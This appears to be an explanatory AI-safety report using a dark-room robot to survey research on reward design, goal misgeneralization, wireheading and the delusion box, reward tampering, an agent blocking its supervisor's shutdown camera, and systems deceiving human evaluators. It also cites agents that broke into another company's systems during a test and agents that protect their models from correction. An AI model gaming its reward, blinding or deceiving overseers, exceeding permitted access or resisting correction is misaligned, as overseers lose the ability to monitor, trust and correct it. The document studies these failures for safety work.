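They don't prove that these properties have the same effect everywhere. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

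Their clearest practical example is an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent learned from a reward function trained on human judgements. To complete the level, the player has to cross a ladder and get a key. The reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going for the key, because it could collect the reward there at every step and completing the level would have ended the game.

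Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that helps people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn to resist their compulsions for gradually longer periods. If the therapist earned a reward each time a patient resisted briefly, it could earn more by repeating the easy exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

Conflating value with reward is dangerous because the agent earns a state's full value again at every step it spends there. Value is harmless as a shaping potential because the agent earns only the increase when it moves to a more valuable state, and must give back that gain when it leaves.

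### When people's choices teach the reward

Designers often don't write a reward function by hand. Instead, a person compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices. The usual method assumes that the person prefers the clip with more reward in it. If $R(h)$ is the total reward in clip $h$, the assumed probability of choosing $h$ over $h'$ is

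$$\sigma\big(R(h) - R(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

People also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore model a person who adds the value of the clip's last state to the reward within it. Theorem 2 describes what happens when the program learns from this person but makes the usual assumption. If it has unlimited data, and every comparison shows two possible single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. The degree of conflation is then 1. (The theorem also requires the comparisons to link all the states.)

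Theorem 3 applies that result to the three-state example. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever

$$M > \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this means any $M$ above about 1.01, so the agent can miss the terminal goal even if that goal isn't exceptionally valuable.

The same misunderstanding could happen in the dark room. Suppose a person who knows the task compares two one-step clips, one of the robot turning on the light and one of it waiting. Including future rewards, turning on the light is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.2. Under the same type of model, the person prefers the clip with the light about 69% of the time, since $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. A program that treated this preference as a comparison of immediate rewards would infer that turning on the light gives a reward 0.8 higher than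 waiting, when the reward is 1 lower.

If the program gave the robot more than 1 point for every step that ended in a lit room, the robot would stand in the light forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, 1 point per step adds up to 10, the same as the robot gets for pressing the blue block.

Longer clips reduce the problem but may not remove it. Marklund and colleagues expect a program trained on them to learn a mixture of reward and value. In the dark room, the person could compare complete episodes, which leave no future to consider. Some episodes would have to include the robot flicking the switch repeatedly. Otherwise, the program might assign part of the blue block's reward to the switch and still match every choice the person made.

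*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes another remedy: learning the reward and the value as two separate functions from the same choices. The program could then attribute the person's liking for the light to the value function rather than the reward function. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that even a little remaining overlap can do serious damage.

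### Does the dark room have the two properties?

The robot can press the blue block only once per episode, so the high reward is hard to revisit within one episode. If the robot also counts rewards from later episodes, the difficulty depends on how soon the next episode starts.

The table compares a room that resets immediately with one that takes 100 steps to reset, during which the robot earns nothing. Both columns use the average reward per step, without discounting.

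| | Resets at once | Resets after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best average task reward per step | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| Bonus for turning the light on that makes flicking for ever better than finishing | None is large enough | Above 2.2 |
| Reward for each step that ends in the light that makes standing still better than finishing | Above 9 | Above 0.09 |

If the room resets immediately, a robot that finishes the task is in the dark again and can earn the bonus for turning on the light every second step, as often as a robot that only flicks the switch. It also gets the 10 points, so no bonus, however large, makes flicking the switch forever the better choice. If the reset takes a long time, the robot loses bonuses by finishing the task, and a reward of 0.1 points for each step in the light is then enough to stop it from pressing the block.

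The lit room is valuable, and the robot can stay there or return any number of times. Standing in the light earns 0, which is well below the best policy's average of 4.5 when the room resets at once, but only slightly below the best average of 0.09 when the reset is slow. In the slow case, a robot stuck in the light wastes its time but does little other harm. Flicking the switch forever is worse, since it earns −1 at every step.

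### Can a trained agent make the same mistake?

Marklund and colleagues study mistakes in the reward function, but an agent with a correct reward function may still pursue a means when it no longer serves the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key.

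Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes pictures of the keys it had already collected, shown in a corner of the screen, distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

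Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this goal because it came across keys more often than rewards. Its behaviour also fits a simpler rule, such as "go to any key you can see". That rule had always worked because the agent had never seen a spare key, and nothing in training taught it when to stop.

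An agent may also have more than one goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues placed a coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. The agent's critic gave its highest value estimates to places beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it reached the wall.

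*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a grid world where an agent collects apples and avoids monsters. One trained agent gathered more shields and fewer apples than another, although only apples earned points.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built their own version of keys and chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of training mazes that were of the test type. With ordinary training, the agent collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were of that type. In a different maze, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

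They argue this happens because an agent loses little on average by being wrong in rare situations. Training seldom finds the exact best policy, so it may stop at one that is wrong only in those situations. They propose training the agent on the situations with the highest regret, where its score falls furthest short of the best possible. They prove that an agent that nearly minimised its worst regret would also score close to the best possible in the new situations.

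The method depends on how well the training program can estimate the best possible score. When the program could calculate that score exactly, the most flexible version worked in all three test environments, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 revealed the difference. In the keys and chests environment, the same version did worse than ordinary training when the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's own results. The agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the program underestimated how far the agent's score there fell below the best possible one.

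One theory of how reinforcement makes an action such as looking motivating in itself comes from work on human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises an account by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They think human values are made up of *shards*, which are influences on decisions that rewarding events create and particular situations activate.

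In their example, a baby has already learned to grab and drink any juice it sees. One day some juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn round, sees it and drinks it. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the drinking, because both came before it. After many repetitions, the thought that there is juice behind it is enough to make the baby turn round.

The dark-room robot learns to use the switch in much the same way, when flicking it gets some of the credit for the blue block. However, the robot may learn a rule that depends on the situation, such as "when both blocks look grey, flick the switch", which stops applying once the room is lit. The baby likewise learns to turn round when it expects juice behind it, not to turn round for its own sake. Critics object that the theory doesn't explain how such simple rules combine into an agent that plans. The juice story also illustrates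 the theory rather than providing experimental evidence for it.

### Testing the robot in a lit room

If every training episode starts in the dark, robots that have learned quite different things may all turn on the light, press the blue block and score 8. A tester could tell some of them apart by turning on the light before the robot starts.

| What the robot has learned | What it does in the lit room | Task reward |
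|---|---|---|
| Flick the switch if both blocks look grey | Presses the blue block | 10 |
| Always flick the switch first, then press a block | Turns the light off and guesses | −1 on average |
| Make the light come on, then press the blue block | Turns the light off and on again, then presses the blue block | 6.2 |
| Get the room lit, then press the blue block | Presses the blue block | 10 |

The lit-room test is easier to interpret than the humming block from the start of the report. The hum lets a robot find the blue side without light, so a robot that still flicked the switch might value light for its own sake, or it might not have learned what the hum means. In the lit room, the robot needs no new skill, because it has already learned to press by colour.

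But a test in the lit room can't show whether a robot values a lit room for its own sake, because the tester has already provided the light and the robots in the first and last rows behave identically. To tell them apart, the tester would have to teach the robot to follow the hum, then put it back in the dark with a humming block. Turning on the light first would then lower its score from 10 to 8.

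If the robot fails the lit-room test, the designer could include lit rooms in its training. A robot that always flicks the switch first loses 11 points in each episode that starts in the light. If only 1% of episodes started that way, it would lose an average of 0.11 points per episode, so training might not correct the habit. The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest trying a much larger share, although the right figure will vary by task.

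### What a reward for the result leaves open

A robot that values light only as a means to its goal can still turn it on when nobody would have allowed it. Suppose someone is asleep in the dark room. The robot loses 1 point for moving the switch but nothing for waking the sleeper, because the designer left that harm out of the reward. Turning on the light is therefore still worth 8 points.

Suppose a closed drawer contains a note that gives the position of the blue block, the same information the light provides. If opening the drawer takes less effort and loses only half a point, it is worth 8.5 and the robot will choose it, even if the drawer is full of private letters. The reward for the blue block makes any source of information about its position valuable, no matter who owns the information.

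Information about how a task is scored can be valuable in the same way. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test. In METR's interpretation, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

One response is to penalise *side effects*, changes to the world that the task didn't call for, but this also penalises turning on the light. If the robot loses $p$ points for changing anything other than the blocks, the light is worth $8 - p$ points, so the robot does better by guessing when $p$ is above 8. The penalty also makes the switch harder to learn. Early in training, the robot gains from using the switch only if its probability of then pressing the blue block is above $(10 + p)/18$. That threshold is 0.72 when $p$ is 3, compared with 0.56 without the penalty.

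The designer could penalise only the changes that remain at the end. If the penalty for leaving the light on is more than 2 points, the robot's best plan is to turn it on, look, turn it off again and press the block from memory, which scores 6.2 in total. This saves electricity but still wakes the sleeper. A robot without a memory couldn't follow this plan.

Such penalties can also miss the more serious intrusion. They discourage changing the world in order to look, which is often harmless, but permit looking that leaves no trace. A robot that opens the drawer, reads the note and closes the drawer again leaves everything as it was, and one that only turns its camera towards an open letter changes nothing in the room.

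A larger penalty for waking the sleeper would help, but the robot will still turn on the light if the gain outweighs the penalty. If the designer sets the penalty at 50 points and the blocks later become worth +100 and −100, turning on the light is worth −1 + 90 − 50 = 39, so the robot will wake the sleeper. If the designer wants the lamp to stay off whatever is at stake, the designer must forbid the robot to use the switch while someone is asleep.

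The designer could therefore set permissions separately from the reward by listing the ways the robot may gather information and the conditions for using them. If the list doesn't cover a case, the robot could ask first. Van Roy makes a similar suggestion about King Midas, whose wish turned even his food to gold. A genie that recognised it was unsure what the king wanted could have asked him whether he really meant everything.

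Restricting what the robot is allowed to do may reduce its score. Suppose it can ask someone in the next room where the blue block is, but loses 2 points for the interruption. Asking is then worth −2 + 9 = 7 points, while turning on the light is worth 8, so a robot that is free to use the switch will turn on the light. If the switch is off limits, the robot will ask instead, and the designer gives up 1 point to let the sleeper rest.

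## When the reward is computed from what the agent sees

The block robot earns 10 points for pressing a block that is actually blue, regardless of how it looks. If a designer instead computes the reward from a robot's sensor readings, the robot may avoid turning on the light rather than treat it as a sub-goal.

A cleaning robot is in a dark room with three pieces of rubbish on the floor. At each step it loses 1 point per piece counted, and it loses another point when it flicks the light switch. It can't find the rubbish in the dark, but in the light it removes one piece per step. As before, each step of delay multiplies a loss by 0.9. The designer can count either the pieces on the floor or the pieces in the robot's camera image. The table gives both counts at the start of each step for a robot that turns on the light and cleans.

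| Step | What the robot does | Pieces on the floor | Pieces in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flicks the switch | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | Removes a piece | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Removes a piece | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Removes the last piece | 1 | 1 |
| 4 onwards | Waits | 0 | 0 |

If the designer counts pieces on the floor, the total losses are

$$\text{dark: } \frac{3}{1 - 0.9} = 30, \qquad \text{light: } 1 + 3 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.729 \times 1 \approx 9.05$$

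If the designer counts pieces in the image, they are

$$\text{dark: } 0, \qquad \text{light: } 1 + 0 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.729 \times 1 \approx 6.05$$

The floor-scored robot therefore turns on the light and cleans, while the image-scored robot leaves the light off and doesn't clean. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because at 10 points per piece the image-scored robot would lose about 51.5 points by turning on the light and would still lose nothing by leaving it off.

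If the light is already on, cleaning loses 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61 points under either score. The robot scored on its image can do better by turning the light off, which loses 4 points (3 for the rubbish it sees on that step and 1 for using the switch) and nothing afterwards. With only two pieces on the floor, cleaning loses 2.9 points and turning the light off loses 3, so the same robot would clean, and a tester who tried it only on small messes would think it worked.

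*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the same failure in a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. Capping the reward would not prevent this, because a robot with its eyes shut already has a perfect score. If the robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning instead, it may make messes to clean them up. If the robot here earned 1 point for each piece it put in the bin, it would turn on the light and earn about 1.4 points in total. It could raise the total to about 4.5 by then tipping one piece out and picking it up again forever.

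Scoring the floor requires something to measure the rubbish, and that measurement can be distorted. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates an *inner* reward $\check r$, which a judge bases on the true state, from the reward $r = d_s(\check r)$ that reaches the agent. The function $d_s$ describes any distortion between the two and depends on the state $s$, which the agent can change. For example, a scale under the floor would work in the dark, but the robot might find a way to jam it. The theory of monitored MDPs does not cover a jammed scale because it assumes that monitors are truthful.

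Training may not show which score the robot has learned to pursue. *Environmental goals* warns that if an image always accompanies the thing it shows, an agent that seems to want the thing may only have learned to want the image. In a room where the light never goes out and the robot can't cover its camera, the two counts of rubbish agree at every step.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) generalised the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to replace any observation with another. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

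| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal, which is part of its observations | Sets the signal to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as soon as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a predictable series |
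| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use the box consistently |

The agents have to learn whether such a box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P \times 1$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent could earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

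$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that averages half the maximum reward will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that averages 90% of the maximum needs to be about 91% sure, so an agent that does better at its task needs more evidence before it cheats.

The reinforcement-learning agent has to alter only the reward signal, so it can still see the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves by replacing everything they see. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can read and rewrite an agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something changes its program. The agent may have to keep watching its surroundings to prevent this. Seeing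 would then be an implicit sub-goal again, but it would serve to protect the agent's code rather than to complete any task the designer had in mind.

Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them in formal language. The knowledge-seeking agent's good behaviour may also depend on what the box can generate. Hibbard writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agent may prefer the real world if the box can't generate truly random observations and the agent can't predict the world. A box with a source of pure noise might offer the agent more surprises than the world does. An agent that values all knowledge also has no particular reason to pick up rubbish.

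### Blocking someone else's camera

A robot can also gain by blinding its supervisor. Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a robot on a grid with six blocks and a hole. The designer wants one block in the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row into the hole, and a simple program turns the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block there.

The robot earns at most 1 point, and its probability of receiving that point rises with the number of blocks in the hole, from 0.99 with one block to 0.9999 (1 − 0.01²) with two and 0.999999999999 with six. The robot therefore pushes one block in front of the camera, pushes the other five into the hole, and then pushes in the block that was hiding them.

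The agent gets no reward for blocking the camera itself, so a blocked camera is an implicit sub-goal in the same sense as a lit room. As with the light, achieving it is worthwhile only if it adds more reward than the extra moves take away. All the extra blocks together add less than 0.01 to the expected reward, and every move carries a small penalty. If blocking the camera and moving the extra blocks takes 20 extra moves, the plan is worthwhile only when the penalty is below about 0.0005 per move. That may be why a commenter on *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* recalled a demonstration in which the best move was exactly what the humans wanted.

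Armstrong programmed the animated version and reported how the robot behaved as it planned further ahead. At a planning depth of 6, the robot pushed one block into the hole and the camera turned it off, as intended. At 17, it blocked the camera and then pushed in two blocks, and at 20 it pushed in all of them. The robot had the same incentives at a depth of 6, but it couldn't plan far enough ahead to act on them.

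Armstrong argued that a robot without any model of the camera could learn the trick by trial and error. Gwern tested this with a neural network in *DQN agent in toy control problem*. The network seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to push one into the bottom row first within 30,000, but Gwern found it hard to tell what it had learned. The test also made extra blocks worth far more than in Armstrong's version, because each block that reached the hole had its own 80% chance of earning a point. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes Armstrong's argument.

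### Two robots as causal diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* lets us compare the incentives of the floor-scored and image-scored robots without calculating their scores. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow runs into a decision from something the agent knows when it decides.

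For the floor-scored robot, the path from the switch to the loss is

$$\text{flick} \to \text{light} \to \text{image} \dashrightarrow \text{next action} \to \text{rubbish on floor} \to \text{loss}$$

The rubbish also has an arrow to the image, and the flick has its own arrow to the loss because of the 1 point. The image affects the loss only by helping the robot choose its next action.

The image-scored robot's diagram has the same path from the switch to the rubbish, but no arrow from the rubbish straight to the loss. The rubbish affects the loss only through later images. Each image has an arrow to the loss, which creates a shorter path:

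$$\text{flick} \to \text{light} \to \text{image} \to \text{loss}$$

This robot can change its loss by changing the image, whether or not it ever does anything about the rubbish.

#### When information can be valuable

The diagrams also show when an observation can have value of information, the quantity calculated for the dark room earlier. In symbols, for a single decision $D$, an observation $X$ can have value only if

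$$X \not\perp U \mid \text{Fa}_D \setminus \{X\}$$

for some reward $U$ that the decision can affect. $\text{Fa}_D$ stands for the decision together with everything the agent knows when it makes it. The condition means that $X$ could still tell the agent something about the reward, given the decision and its other observations. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that this criterion is *complete*: whenever a diagram meets it, some choice of numbers makes the observation valuable.

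In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. A weather forecast can help him because it is evidence about the weather, which affects the grass. Knowing whether the newspaper has arrived can't help, because nothing connects its arrival to the grass. In the block room, the image is evidence about the position of the blue block, which affects the reward, so the image can have value. The diagram is the same in the dark, where the image's value is zero, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

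#### When an agent has reason to control something

Asking what an agent would like to control gives too long a list. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no means of causing one. They therefore count only what the agent can influence. In their definition, an agent has a *control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible situation and some alternative decision $d$ for which

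$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward under the optimal policy. $U_{X_d}$ is the total if $X$ behaves as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. For the block robot, $X$ is the light and $d$ is leaving the switch alone. The robot still loses 1 point for flicking the switch, but the room stays dark and it has to guess, so its expected total falls from 8 to −1. The totals differ, so the robot has an incentive to control the light.

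Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a reward. (The theorem covers a single decision, and the block robot makes two. Everitt and colleagues suggest treating a whole policy as one decision, though this hides which of the agent's choices the incentive belongs to.)

By this criterion, both cleaning robots can have an incentive to control the image, because the image lies on a path to the loss in both diagrams. A further rule distinguishes them. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. This condition holds for the floor-scored robot but not for the image-scored one.

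*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that an agent that wants better information from a variable gains nothing by fixing the variable at a chosen value, though it may gain a lot by making it track something else. For example, taping a photograph of a room with blue on the left over the block robot's lens would be useless, because the robot would still press the wrong block half the time. But the image-scored robot would get a perfect score from a photograph of a clean floor.

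### Tampering with what the reward function receives

Everitt and colleagues call the photograph a case of *RF-input tampering*, where RF stands for reward function. The agent gives false information to the program that calculates its reward, without changing the program itself. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a fault in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

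Their formal model adds a variable $\Theta^O$ that describes how the observation depends on the parts of the world that matter to the task:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

Some variation in $\Theta^O$ is normal, since the view changes whenever the robot turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes $\Theta^O$ outside the range the designer intended. By this definition, an image-scored robot that starts in the dark and stays there is exploiting a badly chosen score, but it isn't tampering. Turning off the light counts as tampering if the designer didn't expect the robot to work in the dark.

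To illustrate tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a grid where an agent is meant to push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture stuck to the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

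Giving the reward function its own camera as a safeguard can remove a reason for the agent not to block it. When the two share a camera, an agent that blocks it also blinds itself, and it may still need to see. With separate cameras, the agent can cover the one used to compute its reward and keep its own sight. Armstrong's robot had this arrangement. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

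Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the incentive itself. One is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer can write a reward function that gives reward only while the agent has followed that policy. In the cleaning room, a program could subtract 1 point at each step for every piece of rubbish that the robot had not yet put in the bin. The robot would lose 30 points in the dark and 9.05 in the light, as with the floor score. But the programmer would have to know that there were three pieces, and the program would have to detect when a real piece went into the bin. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for one exact policy is of little use, since programming that policy directly would usually be easier.

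### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which is to reward an agent according to its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that closes its eyes still believes there is rubbish on the floor. If it believes there are three pieces, it loses 3 points at each step, just as the robot scored on the actual state of the floor does.

Now suppose the robot isn't sure that there is any rubbish. It assigns probability $x$ to three pieces and $1 - x$ to none, and loses 1 point for each piece it expects to be there. Its expected losses are

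$$\text{dark: } 30x, \qquad \text{light: } 1 + 3x + 5.05x$$

The robot turns on the light if $x$ is above about 0.046. This is sensible if its beliefs are accurate, because a room that is almost certainly clean isn't worth checking.

But a robot that wrongly puts the probability at 4% will stay in the dark with three pieces of rubbish. It expects to lose 0.12 points at each step and does, so the score never reveals the mistake. A floor-scored robot with the same belief would also leave the light off at first, but it would lose 3 points on the first step and, if it could see its score, know at once that the rubbish was there. A reward based on beliefs therefore removes the incentive to fake observations, but it also means the score can't serve as an independent check on those beliefs.

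Hibbard concedes that the method needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with such a bad model will have serious problems whatever its reward. That is true of the pistol, but an undetected error about the rubbish may persist because it does the robot no other harm.

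Everitt and colleagues add three conditions for the method to work:

- The reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. In a neural network these are long lists of numbers, and the agent could earn reward by entering an internal state that the function misreads.
- Observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. A network that learns only to predict its next image can predict "black" perfectly in a room that is always dark, without representing the rubbish at all.
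- The meaning of the numbers must not change. One version of a model might write 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might write it as (0.1, 0.9), so an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite.

Because retraining can change the agent's goals in this way, an agent that plans ahead may try to protect its model from correction. Everitt and colleagues show that a designer can remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model will choose all its future actions. If the model stays private to the agent and the reward function is fixed, such an agent has no reason to influence later versions of its model. They reach these conclusions from diagrams and leave practical tests of the designs to later work.

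### Why would a surprise-minimiser leave the dark?

*Predictive processing*, a theory of the brain, faces a problem very similar to that of the image-scored robot. According to this theory, brains constantly predict their sensory input and use both perception and action to reduce their prediction errors. The *surprise* of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model gave it. Critics ask why a creature that minimises surprise would not find a dark, quiet room and stay there, an objection known as the *dark-room problem*.

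In the block room, the robot is certain to see grey in the dark, so its surprise there is 0. If it flicks the switch, it will see one of two equally likely arrangements, with a surprise of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A robot rewarded only for predicting its next image would leave the light off. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent goes further and programs the delusion box to show it something predictable.

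Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the agent's model, which includes expectations about the kind of life it leads. People expect food, company and changing surroundings, so they would find a permanently dark room very surprising.

For example, suppose the robot's model gives a dark image a probability of 1% at every step, and each of the two lit arrangements 49.5%. A step in the dark then has a surprise of 4.6 and a step in the light 0.7, so the robot turns on the light. The reply therefore refutes the claim that minimising surprise *always* leads to the dark.

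One objection is that the reply explains too much. If the model gave the dark image a probability of 99% instead, the theory would predict that the robot stays in the dark. Either behaviour fits some set of expectations. The theory makes a definite prediction only if we can work out those expectations from something other than the behaviour, such as the animal's evolutionary history.

Another objection is that a robot kept in the dark for a thousand steps should learn that the dark is normal, and its surprise there would then fall towards 0. To keep seeking light, it has to keep "expecting" light despite the evidence. An expectation that resists evidence and drives action is hard to distinguish from a desire, and $\log p(o)$ then acts as a reward for observing $o$. The theory would then be describing the robot's desire for light as a prediction without explaining why the robot has it.

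If the expectations concern only images, a photograph of a lit room would satisfy them too. A defender of the theory can answer that animals also have expectations about the state of their bodies, such as being fed, which a picture can't meet for long. That answer replaces an image score with something closer to a floor score. Later versions, called *active inference*, also favour actions that are likely to reduce uncertainty. This gives the robot a reason to flick the switch, but it is an addition to the original principle of avoiding surprise.

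### People who see only part of what happened

A person who judges an AI system from a video or a written report is also scoring a representation of what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The human evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it.

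Lang, Emmons and colleagues studied this kind of feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Under their assumptions, a system trained on it learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator. They prove that if the resulting policy isn't optimal, it differs from the optimal policy in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes the evaluator overestimate its work, as a cleaning robot would by sweeping rubbish under a rug. In *overjustification*, it gives up real performance to correct an underestimate, as a robot that could clean by touch would if it turned on the light just so the evaluator could watch.

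Lang and Forré propose interpreting the feedback according to what the evaluator believed. If someone approves because she thinks the hand has grasped the ball, the training program should reward grasping the ball, not holding the hand in front of it. In their model, a person values certain features of what happened. The true value of an episode $\xi$ and the score a person gives after seeing $o$ are

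$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

where $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes feature $\omega$, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how much of it there really was, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how much of it the person believes there was.

Suppose the features in the cleaning room are the number of pieces in the bin and the number under the rug. An evaluator sees a photograph of a bare floor, believes that all three pieces are in the bin and gives 3 points. The program can infer from this that a binned piece is worth 1 point. It can't learn what a piece under the rug is worth from any number of such photographs, because none of them makes the evaluator believe that anything is hidden.

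A photograph with the rug lifted solves the problem. If the evaluator sees two pieces under the rug, believes the third is in the bin and gives −1, then each hidden piece must be worth −1, since 1 − 2 = −1. The training program can now give −3 to a robot that hides all three pieces, even when the photograph would have fooled the evaluator. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* if the program can recover the value of every possible episode in this way. They prove that a model is complete when the feature combinations the evaluator believes in, across all observations, are varied enough to generate every combination that can really occur.

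The method requires information about what the robot really did and what the evaluator believed about it. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features that person cares about. They show that a less exact model can be enough if it can represent everything the true one could, and suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model. The work is theoretical, and they present that suggestion as preliminary.

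Forbidding an AI system to interfere with what people see can also exclude useful behaviour, though it would be simpler. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study an assistant that shares a person's goals but has to learn some of the details. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes hide information from the person, even when the person acts optimally, because the person can learn something the assistant knows from what it chooses to hide. If the person considers only immediate results, the assistant may also hide information to find out what the person prefers. For example, if a robot briefly covers the price tags on two lamps, its owner's choice shows which lamp she likes better. This second reason for hiding information disappears if she can tell the robot what she prefers.
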